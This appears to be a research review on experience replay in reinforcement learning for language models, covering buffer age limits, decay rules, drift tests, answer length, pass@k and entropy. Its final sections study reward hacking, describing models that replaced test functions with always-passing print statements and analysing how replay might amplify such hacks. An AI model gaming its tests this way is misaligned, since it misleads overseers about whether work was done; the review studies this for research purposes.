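| 60 steps | 26.66 |

Average accuracy was 16.49 percent with a 1-step age limit, 16.58 with 10 steps and 15.28 with 60, compared with 15.75 without replay. Each result comes from a single run. The 10-step limit's lead over the 1-step limit may be noise, since the 10-step method averaged about two points lower across three seeds. The evidence against reusing very old answers is stronger, since the 60-step run did worse than the run without replay on both measures.

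The age cap changes when training replays an answer, but hardly changes how often. Training draws half as many stored answers as fresh ones. If the buffer holds T steps of answers, training draws each one an average of 0.5/T times per step for T steps, or 0.5 times in total, whatever T is. Extra repetition therefore cannot explain the decline at 60 steps. More likely causes are that the model has moved away from the stored answers and that their advantages are outdated. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a 1-step buffer has too little to recycle, but it supplies as many replayed answers as a 10-step buffer, only from a smaller selection.

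### Deriving a gradual decay

A hard cap of ten steps, for example, keeps a nine-step-old answer at full weight but discards an eleven-step-old one. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a gradual alternative called FreshPER. Ma and colleagues argue that an answer's original priority becomes misleading as the model changes, so old answers with high priorities crowd out more useful ones.

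They base the decay on effective sample size. Suppose training reuses n answers from an older policy and weights each by its importance ratio w, computed for the whole answer. The effective sample size is the number of answers from the current policy that would give an equally precise estimate:

ESS = n / (1 + Var(w))

If half the ratios are 0.2 and half are 1.8, their variance is 0.64, and 100 stored answers are worth about 61 fresh ones.

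The average of w over the older policy's answers is always 1, so 1 + Var(w) equals the average of w². The logarithm of that average is the Rényi divergence of order 2, written D₂, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. D₂ is never smaller than the more familiar Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It follows that

ESS = n × exp(−D₂) ≤ n × exp(−KL)

Everything up to this point is exact. The next step is a heuristic, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the KL divergence grows by a constant amount c with each training step, so that after Δ steps it is about c × Δ. The bound then shrinks exponentially with age. Writing τ for 1/c, they set

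priority = (|reward| + ε) × exp(−Δ/τ)

where ε is a small constant.

The linear assumption holds only for some kinds of training. For two similar policies, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between their weights. If successive updates follow a random walk, that squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, as assumed. If the updates keep pointing in the same direction, it grows with the square of the number of steps, and old answers lose value faster than the formula implies. The learning rate in these experiments also rises for ten steps and then declines, so c cannot stay constant. Ma and colleagues do not estimate c. They treat τ as a setting to tune and use 500 steps by default.

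### FreshPER's results

Ma and colleagues compared FreshPER with training without replay and with standard prioritized replay, which uses the same reward-based priority but no decay. The tasks included answering questions with a search engine, competition math, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and FrozenLake, in which the model crosses a slippery grid. The table shows the highest score each run reached. Sokoban scores range from −1 to +3, and the other figures are success rates.

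| Task | No replay | Prioritized replay without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition math | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

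Standard prioritized replay scored below no replay on all seven tasks, though by only 0.005 on hard Sokoban. FreshPER scored highest on all seven. On two control tasks that were easy or nearly solved from the start, the three methods ended with similar scores.

The decay used by Ma and colleagues seems too mild to explain the rise in search score from 0.336 to 0.742 that they attribute to it. Their sampling rule raises priorities to the power 0.6, so age multiplies an answer's chance of selection by exp(−0.6Δ/500), where Δ is its age in steps. The image version of FrozenLake ran for at most 100 steps, and by the end training still drew the oldest answers 89 percent as often as new ones with the same reward. In the search task, which ran for up to 300 steps, it drew them 70 percent as often. If the buffer gains the same mix of rewards at every step, the decay lowers the average age of a replayed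 answer at step 300 only from 150 steps to about 141.

According to the paper's list of settings, standard prioritized replay also differed from default FreshPER by correcting for uneven drawing. Every run used the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. It shows that one replay configuration worked much better than another, but not that the decay was responsible.

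The tests of τ are cleaner, because they vary only the decay.

| Decay constant τ | Sokoban, simple | FrozenLake, text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.30 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.336 |
| 1,500 | −0.90 | 0.328 |

Faster decay gave the best result on Sokoban and the worst on FrozenLake. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the policy changing more quickly on Sokoban. The FrozenLake differences are hard to interpret because the main table's FrozenLake result for FreshPER, 0.305, matches none of the three runs.

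The paper is inconsistent about eviction. One appendix describes removing the entry with the lowest current priority, while another lists first-in-first-out removal for every experiment. The choice probably had little effect on the results, because the buffer could hold 50,000 episodes and no run lasted longer than 400 steps. If each step added 128 episodes, the buffer would take 391 steps to fill.

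In a longer run, the choice would matter a great deal. With rewards of 0 and 1, a failure's priority is ε, even when it is new. If ε is 0.01 and τ is 500, a success takes about 2,300 steps to fall to the priority of a new failure. A full buffer that removes the lowest-priority answer would therefore discard nearly all its failures before any success, even an old one.

### Testing how far the model has moved

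Park and Chang test directly for the change that the other rules infer from age. Before replaying a group g, they compute the current model's probability for each stored token and compare it with the probability at generation:

Policy Drift(g) = average over the group's tokens of ( log π_current(token) − log π_old(token) )²

Training uses the group only if its Policy Drift is at or below a threshold. The threshold is 0.001 for math, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3 percent in each token's probability. For agents that search, it is 0.01, or about 10 percent.

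Policy Drift squares each token's change in log-probability, which penalizes changes concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose two groups have four tokens each. In the first, every token's log-probability has changed by 0.02, and in the second, only one has changed, by 0.08. The average absolute change is 0.02 in both, but Policy Drift is 0.0004 in the first and 0.0016 in the second, so only the first passes the math threshold. In a comparison on math, the squared version filled 81 percent of the available replay places over steps 350 to 500, while a version using absolute changes filled 88 percent. The squared version still had higher validation accuracy, 36.1 percent against 34.3 percent.

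But averaging can hide an important change in a long answer. Suppose every answer in a group has 1,000 tokens, and in each one the decisive token has fallen to a tenth of its old probability while the rest are unchanged. The group's Policy Drift is then 0.0053, which fails the math threshold but passes the search threshold.

In the math runs, replayed groups were between 1 and 7 steps old and averaged 2.67 steps, with 44 percent at least 3 steps old. The buffer's capacity of 512 groups also limited these ages, since the oldest group it held was only 8 steps old. An age limit would have been a poor substitute for the test, which rejected some groups from the previous step and accepted others several steps old. Near the end of the run, when training became unstable, the model changed so quickly that few of the groups entering the buffer stayed usable for long, and the average age of accepted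 groups fell to 1.26 steps.

Park and Chang tried three thresholds on the search task. The replay divergence in the table is the per-token KL divergence between the current model and the models that generated the replayed groups.

| Threshold | Groups accepted (%) | Replay divergence, early to late | Training score, mid-run | Training score, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.4 | 0.0005 to 0.00003 | 0.365 | 0.432 |
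| 0.01 | 40.2 | 0.0021 to 0.0022 | 0.392 | 0.434 |
| 0.1 | 94.4 | 0.0045 to 0.0170 | 0.382 | 0.424 |

The strictest threshold allowed almost no replay, which slowed learning in the first half of training. The loosest threshold let the mismatch nearly quadruple. Final scores differed by only 0.01, so a poor threshold did limited harm in runs of this length. Park and Chang therefore recommend a coarse search, while monitoring the acceptance rate and the divergence, rather than precise tuning. They reused the threshold of 0.01 unchanged for a larger model.

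### Adding to a fresh batch or drawing from one pool

Yoo and colleagues add stored answers to a full batch of fresh ones. The standard method in Atari systems instead pools fresh and stored answers and draws the whole batch from that pool. Yoo and colleagues compared the two methods with the same batch size, priorities and ten-step age cap. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once, from one run per setting.

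| Model size | No replay | One pool | Fresh batch plus replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.32 | 21.02 | 23.24 |
| 1.7 billion | 27.64 | 27.08 | 32.35 |
| 4 billion | 40.92 | 39.08 | 50.98 |

For the largest model, drawing from one pool also cut average accuracy from 26.71 to 23.54 percent. A simpler method that drew whole groups uniformly from a pool averaged 26.94 percent over three seeds, compared with 27.77 percent without replay. That difference is well within the variation between seeds.

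The two methods use very different amounts of old data. When batches are drawn from a pool of one step of fresh answers and ten steps of stored ones, about 9 percent of a batch is fresh, compared with 67 percent when replay is added to a full fresh batch. The average answer in a batch is about 5 steps old with pooling and 1.8 without it. Pooling also wastes some new answers. Each is drawn 1.5 times on average before it is discarded, but if the draws are uniform and independent, about 22 percent are never drawn.

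Adding more replay to a fresh batch does not reliably help. In Park and Chang's naive baseline, which replays the most recent groups, raising the replayed share from a third to a half lowered average math accuracy by about a point and barely changed the score on the search task. Zhan and colleagues found that ExGRPO worked best with a replay share of 50 percent, but that is the share of problems replayed, and only one answer in sixteen is old.

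Adding replayed answers to a full fresh batch improves the data but doesn't reduce the amount of generation. Yoo and colleagues' method used 1.29 times as many training tokens as GRPO over 200 steps of training the 4-billion-parameter model. When they stopped it at the same number of training tokens as GRPO, its average accuracy on the four contest benchmarks was 0.75 points higher. Tian and colleagues emphasize that replay reduces generation only if it replaces some of the fresh answers.

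### How much to replay when generation is costly

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* studies this replacement. In its asynchronous system, inference workers add answers to a first-in-first-out buffer, and trainers sample uniformly from this pool without removing anything, so no share of fresh answers is guaranteed.

*RL Experience Replay* defines μ as the compute needed to generate an answer divided by the compute needed to train on it once. If training on an answer once takes one unit of compute, each answer takes 1 + μ units without replay. With replay, W generation workers and T trainers, all kept busy, use 1 + W/T units per answer trained on. Moving processors from generation to training therefore reduces the compute per update, but training then uses older answers and repeats them more often.

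Suppose each step adds R new answers and trains on B answers from a buffer of size N. Two ratios describe the design. The horizon x = N/R is the number of steps an answer stays in the buffer, and the replay ratio y = B/R is the average number of times training uses it. For a very small learning rate, the best design minimizes

J(x, y) = σ²(x) × (1 + y/μ) × (1/y + 1/x + ρ)

The first factor is the noise in a single answer's update, which grows with the horizon. The second reflects the cost of training on each answer more often. The third describes how well averaging removes the noise, and ρ measures how strongly answers in the buffer are correlated. For a given horizon, the best replay ratio is

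y* = √( μ / (ρ + 1/x) )

With a horizon of 10 steps, ρ = 0.1 and μ = 3, the formula gives about 3.9 uses per answer. If generation takes four times as much compute, the figure doubles to 7.7. If ρ is 0.5 instead, with μ still 3, it falls to 2.2, because repeating similar answers cancels less noise.

The best horizon depends on how quickly old answers become noisy. With μ still at 3 and ρ at 0.1, the best horizon is about 11 steps if σ grows in proportion to x^0.1, and about 3 steps if σ grows in proportion to x^0.2. A modest difference in how fast a model changes can therefore justify very different buffer sizes.

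The learning rate matters too. Stale answers also bias the update, and the proof keeps this bias under control by requiring

x × κ × η ≤ 0.35

where η is the learning rate and κ measures how much bias each unit of movement in the weights introduces. Halving the learning rate doubles the horizon that the proof allows. The formula for J, however, assumes a learning rate so small that only noise remains. It optimizes the speed of learning and takes no account of which behaviors the older answers reinforce.

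The main experiments in *RL Experience Replay* trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition math. With the same compute budget, splitting eight processors into five workers and three trainers matched or beat the baseline of six workers and two trainers. If six to two is the balanced split without replay, then μ is 3, and the new split uses each answer 1.8 times on average. Generation per update would then fall by 44 percent and total computation per update by a third. *RL Experience Replay* reports an overall saving of up to 40 percent of inference compute without a loss of accuracy. Replay slightly slowed progress per update, so the benefit appeared only when runs were compared by computation.

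That difference in accounting helps explain why pooling looked good here but bad in Yoo and colleagues' experiments. They generated a full fresh batch in both conditions, so pooling meant training on less fresh data without saving any computation.

### Why one limit is 10 steps and another is hundreds

Yoo and colleagues remove answers after 10 steps. In FreshPER, an answer's priority halves in about 347 steps (500 × ln 2). The sampling rule raises priorities to the power 0.6, so the answer's chance of selection takes about 578 steps to halve, which is longer than any run in the paper.

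The experiments contradict each other less than they appear to, because they tested ranges that do not overlap. Yoo and colleagues tried caps of up to 60 steps, and Ma and colleagues tried no decay constant below 500. On Sokoban, the shortest constant (a half-life of 347 steps) worked best, so an even shorter one might have done better. Nobody compared the 500-step constant with a cap of 10 steps.

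The effective-sample-size argument does not itself justify FreshPER's default of 500 steps. In Park and Chang's math runs, replayed groups had a KL divergence of about 0.00007 per token late in training, or 0.07 for a 1,000-token answer. Their average age over the run was 2.67 steps, so the divergence was about 0.026 per step, which implies a decay constant of about 40 steps. This rough estimate comes from a different model and includes only groups that passed the test for Policy Drift, but it is closer to the limits that worked for Yoo and colleagues than to FreshPER's default.

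The tasks also differ. Yoo and colleagues trained on math, while many of the FreshPER experiments used small grid games. The best constant differed even between two of those games.

The amount of learning in a step also varies between methods. A step in Yoo and colleagues' method adds half a batch of replay to the fresh answers. A FreshPER step makes one pass over fresh data and then two over replayed batches. Park and Chang's math setup makes six successive updates per step. How far each update moves the model depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore study staleness and learning rate together in *Staleness-Learning Rate Scaling Laws for Asynchronous RLHF*.

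The loss also affects how much harm an old answer can do. For their smallest models and for competition math, Ma and colleagues limited every advantage to between −0.2 and +0.2. With the usual limit of 20, training with replay frequently diverged. In GRPO's group of eight, their limit would shrink the lone success's advantage from 2.65 to 0.2 and each failure's from −0.38 to −0.2. Yoo and colleagues leave advantages at full size, so each use of an old answer can change the model much more.

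Parthasarathy's *How Much Stale Rollout Reuse Can Verifier-Based RLOO Tolerate?* studied the replay ratio, the maximum age of stored answers and the ceiling on importance ratios together on arithmetic puzzles, using RLOO, a relative of GRPO. The three settings interacted, and heavier replay needed a stricter ceiling. An age limit that works with one loss may therefore fail with another.

### How long an early habit can be reinforced

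If a model picks up a rewarded habit early in training and later stops using it, the buffer's rules determine how long stored examples can keep reinforcing that habit.

With a ten-step age cap, old answers that show a habit stop influencing training ten steps after the model last produced it. Yoo and colleagues also switch replay off for the first 20 steps, so the cap removes answers from roughly the first ten steps before replay begins. With first-in-first-out removal, examples of the habit stay in the buffer for N/R steps, or longer if fewer new answers qualify for it.

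FreshPER gives early answers far more influence than later ones, because they enter a nearly empty buffer, where each is more likely to be sampled. If each step adds 128 episodes, each of the two replay batches also holds 128, and all rewards are the same size, a 400-step run replays an episode from the first step about 13 times on average and one from step 200 about 1.5 times. Turning off the decay would hardly change either number. If failures earn zero reward, replay concentrates on successes, so an early success from a model that mostly fails would be replayed even more often.

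The test for Policy Drift sets no time limit of its own. It blocks examples of a habit once the model has clearly moved away from that habit. This prevents replay from reviving old exploits, but also from restoring good methods that the model has dropped. If the model still has the habit and gives its tokens about the same probabilities as before, the examples keep passing the test until the buffer removes them, and replay can keep strengthening the habit.

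All these limits apply to stored answers, but a habit can persist after the stored answers that show it are discarded. If replay keeps the habit common enough to appear in new answers, those that pass the admission rule enter the buffer with an age of zero. A ten-step cap then removes the old examples of the habit while recent ones take their place.

None of the four rules directly limits how many times training uses an answer. Reverb offers such a limit, and Ma and colleagues cite a 2022 method from classical reinforcement learning that lowers an item's priority each time training replays it. Either would limit how much training relies on a single early success, even if the buffer kept it for hundreds of steps.

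## What replay has been shown to change in trained models

Most experiments on replay compare average accuracy. A few also measure how long the model's answers became, how varied they remained, and which stored answers training reused most.

### Answer length

Yoo and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without replay, using three random seeds for each, and measured the length of their answers on five math benchmarks. Correct answers were much shorter than incorrect ones in every case, but replay narrowed the gap. The table shows average lengths in tokens, and the last column shows how much the ratio of correct to incorrect length rose with replay.

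| Model size | Correct, no replay | Correct, replay | Incorrect, no replay | Incorrect, replay | Rise in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 526 | 661 | 3,820 | 3,631 | 33.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 507 | 555 | 2,262 | 2,009 | 23.4% |
| 4 billion | 1,047 | 1,110 | 8,844 | 7,546 | 25.2% |

The ratios come from individual runs, so dividing the averages in the table gives slightly different figures.

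Yoo and colleagues suggest that replay reinforces rare correct answers to hard problems and suppresses rare failures on easy ones. Those correct answers tend to be long. They call this explanation a conjecture because they did not vary the two effects separately. The conjecture fits the smallest model best, where correct answers became 26 percent longer and incorrect ones only 5 percent shorter. In the largest model, most of the change came from incorrect answers, which became 15 percent shorter, but that model had very few lone failures on easy problems to replay early in training.

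Correct answers can also get longer on average because the model solves more hard problems. Judging from the accuracy scores, contest problems made up about 0.7 percent of the smallest model's correct answers without replay and 1.2 percent with it. The evaluation capped this model's answers at 8,192 tokens, so this shift explains at most about 40 of the 135 extra tokens. In the largest model, a similar shift could explain much of the 63-token increase.

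Other buffer settings also affected answer length. The next table shows the average length of all answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting. Answers in the matching run without replay averaged 2,174 tokens.

| Maximum age of stored answers | Uniform drawing | Drawing by absolute advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2,584 | 1,940 |
| 10 steps | 2,121 | 1,938 |
| 30 steps | 1,698 | 1,805 |
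| 60 steps | – | 1,745 |

Under both sampling rules, the model wrote shorter answers when the age limit was longer. The grader checked only the final result, although an answer that hit the length limit would usually fail. A buffer rule can therefore change a property of the answers that the reward does not directly score.

The length comparison does not include the 8-billion-parameter model. In a single run, replay hardly changed that model's average accuracy. Its score rose 1.7 points on one contest, stayed the same on another and fell slightly on two others.

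### A few groups get most of the replay

Park and Chang tracked how often stored groups returned to training in one math run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. More than 56 percent of the groups that entered the buffer with Headroom above 0.8 returned at least once, compared with fewer than 24 percent of those below 0.8.

Replay was uneven even among the high-Headroom groups. They averaged about two replays each, so if 56 percent were replayed at all, those groups averaged about 3.6. Random sampling with the same overall average would replay 86 percent of the high-Headroom groups at least once. Across the whole buffer, most groups were never replayed, and a small subset accounted for most of the replay.

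Early in training, this subset came mainly from hard problems. At step 50, only 8 percent of the answers in the selected groups were correct, compared with 42 percent among all candidates. By step 350 the figures were 39 and 47 percent, and by step 500 the gap had largely closed. Training therefore gave extra weight to the model's answers to hard problems while it was still failing at most of them. Park and Chang measured only how often training used these groups, and did not test whether the final model picked up more habits from them than from others.

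Storing only prompts can also concentrate training, though on particular problems rather than particular answers. *Prompt Replay* makes each prompt wait a set number of steps before it can be reused. A shorter wait concentrates reuse on fewer prompts and increases the risk that the model will overfit, learning those problems too closely.

### Average accuracy and the range of solved problems

Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that tries several approaches to a problem has more chances to solve it than one that repeats the same mistake.

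The table shows how replay changed average accuracy and pass@k, in percentage points, compared with GRPO using the same number of fresh answers. The Park and Chang results use 32 attempts and one run per method. Those from Yoo and colleagues use 8 or 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and average three runs.

| Study and task | Replay method | Average accuracy | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Chang, math, 1.5 billion | Most recent groups | +1.9 | −9.6 |
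| Park and Chang, math, 1.5 billion | Twice as many recent groups | +0.9 | −11.5 |
| Park and Chang, math, 1.5 billion | Headroom with the age-related check | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Park and Chang, search, 3 billion | Most recent groups | +3.5 | +4.5 |
| Park and Chang, search, 3 billion | Headroom with the age-related check | +3.8 | +7.1 |
| Yoo and colleagues, math, 4 billion | Absolute advantage | +1.7 | +6.9 |

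In the first row, the model's average accuracy rose, but its pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts, fell on all five benchmarks, including from 31 to 14 percent on one contest. Someone looking only at average accuracy would have counted this as an improvement. But the same rule raised both measures on the search task, so replaying recent groups does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

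In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, replay raised pass@k by 1.2 points in the smallest model, 2.4 in the middle one and 6.9 in the largest. The gain in the largest model is less certain than it looks, because that model's scores varied more between runs with replay, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points compared with 1.3 without it.

Pass@k can rise without a model's answers becoming more varied. If the model's chance of solving a problem rises from 5 to 10 percent per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts rises from 56 to 81 percent, even if it always uses the same method. A fall in pass@k while average accuracy rises is stronger evidence of narrowing, because the model must have concentrated its successes on fewer problems.

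### Entropy

Entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, usually falls during reinforcement learning as the model settles on the choices that earn rewards. In entropy collapse, it falls so far that the model gives nearly the same answer every time and explores little else.

Published results differ on whether training on old answers preserves entropy. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed buffer does preserve it, along with better pass@k for k above 1, and suggests that older answers make the training data more varied. Xi and colleagues found that under ordinary GRPO, entropy fell faster and training became less stable as the data got staler. They tested old data without the repeated draws of a replay buffer. The two results are compatible if older answers add variety only when the loss and the buffer limit the damage from staleness.

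Park and Chang report that replay delays entropy collapse, but the result depends on the comparison. They ran three versions of training once each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Slower learning alone could also delay collapse, so they measured the delay from the point when each run first reached the same training score.

| Run | Steps until entropy fell to 0.03 | Further steps until it rose back to 0.04 |
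|---|---|---|
| No replay | 318 | 121 |
| No replay, 1.5 times as many fresh answers | 207 | 180 |
| Headroom with the age-related check | 237 | 261 |

Entropy fell 30 steps later with replay than in the run that generated more answers, but it fell later still in the ordinary run without replay. Park and Chang consider the larger run the fairer comparison because it made six weight updates per step, as the replay run did when its batch was full, while the ordinary run made four. Counted in updates, entropy fell after about 1,270 in the ordinary run, 1,240 in the larger run and 1,420 in the replay run. By that count it fell last with replay, but one run of each kind cannot show that the difference is reliable. After falling, entropy also stayed low longest in the replay run.

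The threshold for accepting old groups had a small effect on entropy in the search task. Late in training, entropy was 0.271 with almost no replay, 0.300 with the moderate threshold and 0.255 when nearly every stored group passed. Each figure comes from one run of a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Replay designed to preserve alternatives

*DyJR* (2026) uses stored answers to keep the model from losing solutions it could recently produce. The method, Dynamic Jensen-Shannon Replay, keeps correct answers for up to eight steps. It stores up to 20 percent of each step's answers during the first 20 steps, when entropy falls fastest, and up to 5 percent after that. GRPO trains on fresh answers as usual, and the stored answers only add a penalty for changing the probabilities of their tokens.

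Let u be a stored token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The penalty is 0.05 times the average, over stored tokens, of

f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log( (u + 1)/2 )

This function is zero when u = 1 and positive otherwise. Differentiating it gives the push on the token's log-probability, before multiplying by 0.05:

push = −u × log( 2u/(u + 1) )

DyJR's penalty does not push a token whose probability is unchanged, whereas ordinary GRPO replay keeps raising the probability of a stored success even when that probability has not fallen. If a token's probability has halved, the penalty pushes it back toward its old value with a strength of +0.20. If it has doubled, the push is −0.58. The upward push is strongest, at about 0.23, when the token has fallen to 30 percent of its old probability, and it shrinks to 0.04 when the token has fallen to 1 percent.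 The penalty is therefore better at keeping an alternative available than at restoring one that the model has almost stopped producing.

The researchers checked directly for different solution methods. They generated 16 answers to each of 50 math problems with three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, and had another language model group the answers by mathematical approach. For example, one approach to finding the number of digits in a large product was to pair up its factors of 2 and 5, and another was to use logarithms.

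| Model | Problems with at least two approaches | Average number of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78% | 2.6 |
| After GRPO | 12% | 1.3 |
| After DyJR | 58% | 2.2 |

A similar pattern appeared in a test on database queries. The researchers first trained a model to use five solution formats, each with its own opening phrase. Across 32 sampled answers per question, the model used only one format on 95 percent of questions after GRPO, but at least two on 89 percent after DyJR.

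These differences are large, but the approach counts include coherent methods that led to wrong answers, and the opening phrases show differences in format, not necessarily in reasoning. Both tests also compare DyJR with GRPO without replay, so they do not show whether replaying successes in the usual way reduces the number of approaches. The closest evidence is a comparison of token probabilities, in which the paper's version of *RLEP* put more probability on the most likely token than DyJR did.

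The remaining alternatives seem to have been useful. On a set of hard contest problems, DyJR kept solving more problems as the number of attempts rose to 1,024, and stayed ahead of GRPO. Over six math benchmarks, with three runs per method, it averaged 34.1 percent accuracy, against 29.8 for GRPO and 31.8 for RLEP. A version that just rewarded high entropy showed no such benefit, scoring 29.7 percent in a single run.

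### Why one buffer preserves variety and another narrows it

Replaying stored successes can make a rare method more likely. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a common method or a rare one, and a single token decides which. The model chose the common method 70 percent of the time when it generated the stored answers, and now chooses it 90 percent of the time. The ratio of the current probability to the old one is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for the common method's token. This exceeds GRPO's usual limit of 1.2, so the token adds nothing to the update. The rare method's token has a ratio of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so it still contributes at a third of its original strength.

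Suppose the stored answers are recent and the model already chose the common method 90 percent of the time. Replaying nine successes with the common method and one with the rare method would leave the balance unchanged on average, because training on an unlikely token changes its probability more than training on a likely one. But a set of ten successes has a 35 percent chance of containing no example of the rare method. Each replay of that set makes the model favor the common method more, and fresh answers become less likely to correct the imbalance.

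The effect of replay also depends on which answers the rule selects. Favoring rare successes can help a model solve more problems, which may explain the higher pass@k in the experiments by Yoo and colleagues. Always choosing the answer that is most predictable under the current model could favor the solution method the model already uses most. Repeatedly replaying a small, recent sample may explain the lower pass@k in Park and Chang's math runs, but not why the same rule raised pass@k on search tasks. None of these experiments varied the mix of solution methods in the buffer while keeping everything else fixed.

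### Behaviors these studies did not measure

These studies did not measure whether replay changed a model's honesty, its tone, or its tendency to flatter users or tamper with tests. They mostly scored final answers to math problems and search questions, or ran the model's database queries and programs. The DyJR paper used unit tests to grade coding tasks but did not report whether any program passed by exploiting them. Yoo and colleagues graded answers automatically and did not ask people to judge their quality. Zhan and colleagues examined flawed reasoning behind correct answers, but in runs without replay.

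GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, including those that express confidence, address the user or set the tone. If the rare successes that a buffer favors also tend to sound overconfident, replay would give that style extra training even though the grader never scored it. The length results make such side effects plausible but do not show their size or direction. To measure them, researchers would need to train models with the same prompts, grader and number of updates, changing only the buffer rules, and then test these behaviors separately.

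## Whether replay amplifies reward hacking

No published experiment appears to have held a flawed reward fixed, varied the rules of a replay buffer and measured how often the model hacks. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. They conclude that the outcome depends on the structure of the errors, how readily the model already produces answers that trigger them, and the training setup, including the supply of honest reward. They do not list buffer rules as a factor. The arguments for and against replay amplifying hacking therefore rest on derivations and on experiments that varied something other than buffer rules.

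The closest experiment is in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. The models could edit the function that runs the tests, so they could earn the reward by solving a problem or by replacing its tests. Hacking went through the same three phases in both models, across five random seeds. For about the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they replaced the checks with print statements that always passed, and this hack became dominant. After training, one model hacked 99.9 percent of test problems and the other 78.9 percent.

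Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Each step generated 256 answers, and the limit ranged from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made hacking take over sooner in both models. The limit resembles an admission rule because it changes which rewarded answers the model trains on without changing the reward. The result shows that such a rule can affect when hacking takes over. But the limit discards honest successes and never repeats an answer, so the experiment does not measure the effect of replay.

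### A new hack as a rare success

Replay may amplify reward hacking as soon as a model first finds a hack. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail without cheating, and the eighth passes by rewriting the tests. Training treats the hack like any other lone success and gives it an advantage of 2.65. If all groups look like this, the absolute-advantage rule of Yoo and colleagues uses the hack 2.10 times on average instead of once, and a reward-size rule uses it five times.

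These extra uses do not by themselves show that the model will hack more, because an honest success in the same position would get them too. Replay increases hacking relative to honest success only if hacks gain more from it. A hack and an honest success in the same group have the same reward and the same advantage, so a rule based on either number treats them alike.

The balance between hacks and honest solutions can shift when they come from different problems. Suppose half the groups come from hard problems where the only success is a hack, and half from easier problems that the model solves honestly in four of eight attempts. The table assumes importance ratios near 1 and half as many replayed answers as fresh ones.

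| | Lone hack on a hard problem | Each honest success on an easier problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without replay | 2.65 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Weight with uniform replay | 3.97 | 1.50 | 2.65 |
| Weight with reward-size replay | 6.88 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| Weight with absolute-advantage replay | 5.12 | 1.57 | 3.25 |

Each weight is the answer's advantage times its average number of uses. Without replay, GRPO gives the hack 2.65 times the weight of an honest success. Absolute-advantage replay raises that ratio by 23 percent. The other two replay rules increase both weights by the same factor.

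A replay rule that uses more than the reward could favor hacks even within a group. Zhan and colleagues' method replays the stored success that is most predictable under the current model. A hack that makes the test function always return True may be more predictable than a real solution, because real solutions differ from problem to problem. This is conjecture, since their experiments did not include such a hack.

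Experiments without replay show that a rare hack does not always spread. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common before training and tended to appear in wrong answers. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer and did no lasting harm, while rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers could spread along with the correct behavior.

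*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that much rarer hacks can spread. The researchers asked a model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories at the start and in half of them by step 18. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16 percent at the start to 47.7 percent at step 100 and was still rising.

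The two results are compatible because a story can include "Tuesday" and still meet the request, whereas the phrases that faded in the arithmetic experiment tended to come with mistakes. Replay might matter most for hacks like those phrases. If honest successes would normally displace a hack, repeating its few stored examples could make it last longer, though neither experiment tested this.

### When hacks outnumber honest attempts

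Once hacking is common, the rare outcome in a group may be an honest failure. Suppose seven of eight answers hack the tests and the eighth is an honest attempt that fails. Each hack has an advantage of +0.38, and the honest attempt has one of −2.65. If all groups have this mix, the absolute-advantage rule uses each hack 1.41 times on average and the honest attempt 2.10 times, and each use of the honest attempt makes it less likely.

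This follows from the formulas, but no experiment has measured its effect on a model. Training should make the failed program's mistakes less likely, but GRPO applies the negative advantage to every token, including those in which the model analyzes the problem and sets out a sensible algorithm. The update may therefore make honest solutions, which need the same steps, less common.

An honest success does not offset this. If seven answers hack the tests and the eighth solves the problem, all eight get the same reward, so the usual admission rule rejects the group. An honest success can enter the buffer only if another answer in its group fails.

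The admission rule therefore lowers the success rate of honest attempts in the buffer. Suppose 80 percent of fresh answers are hacks, 10 percent are honest successes and 10 percent are honest failures, so half of the honest attempts succeed. About 57 percent of groups of eight contain a failure and enter the buffer. A model trained on those groups learns from data in which only about a third of honest attempts succeed, while every hack does.

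Only drawing rules that favor large negative advantages add extra training against honest attempts in the reversed group. With rewards of 0 and 1, a rule that draws answers by reward size never replays the honest failure and repeats the hacks instead. Park and Chang's Headroom and Fatemi's rule both give the group a low priority.

### Whether small advantages, clipping and age limits contain the effect

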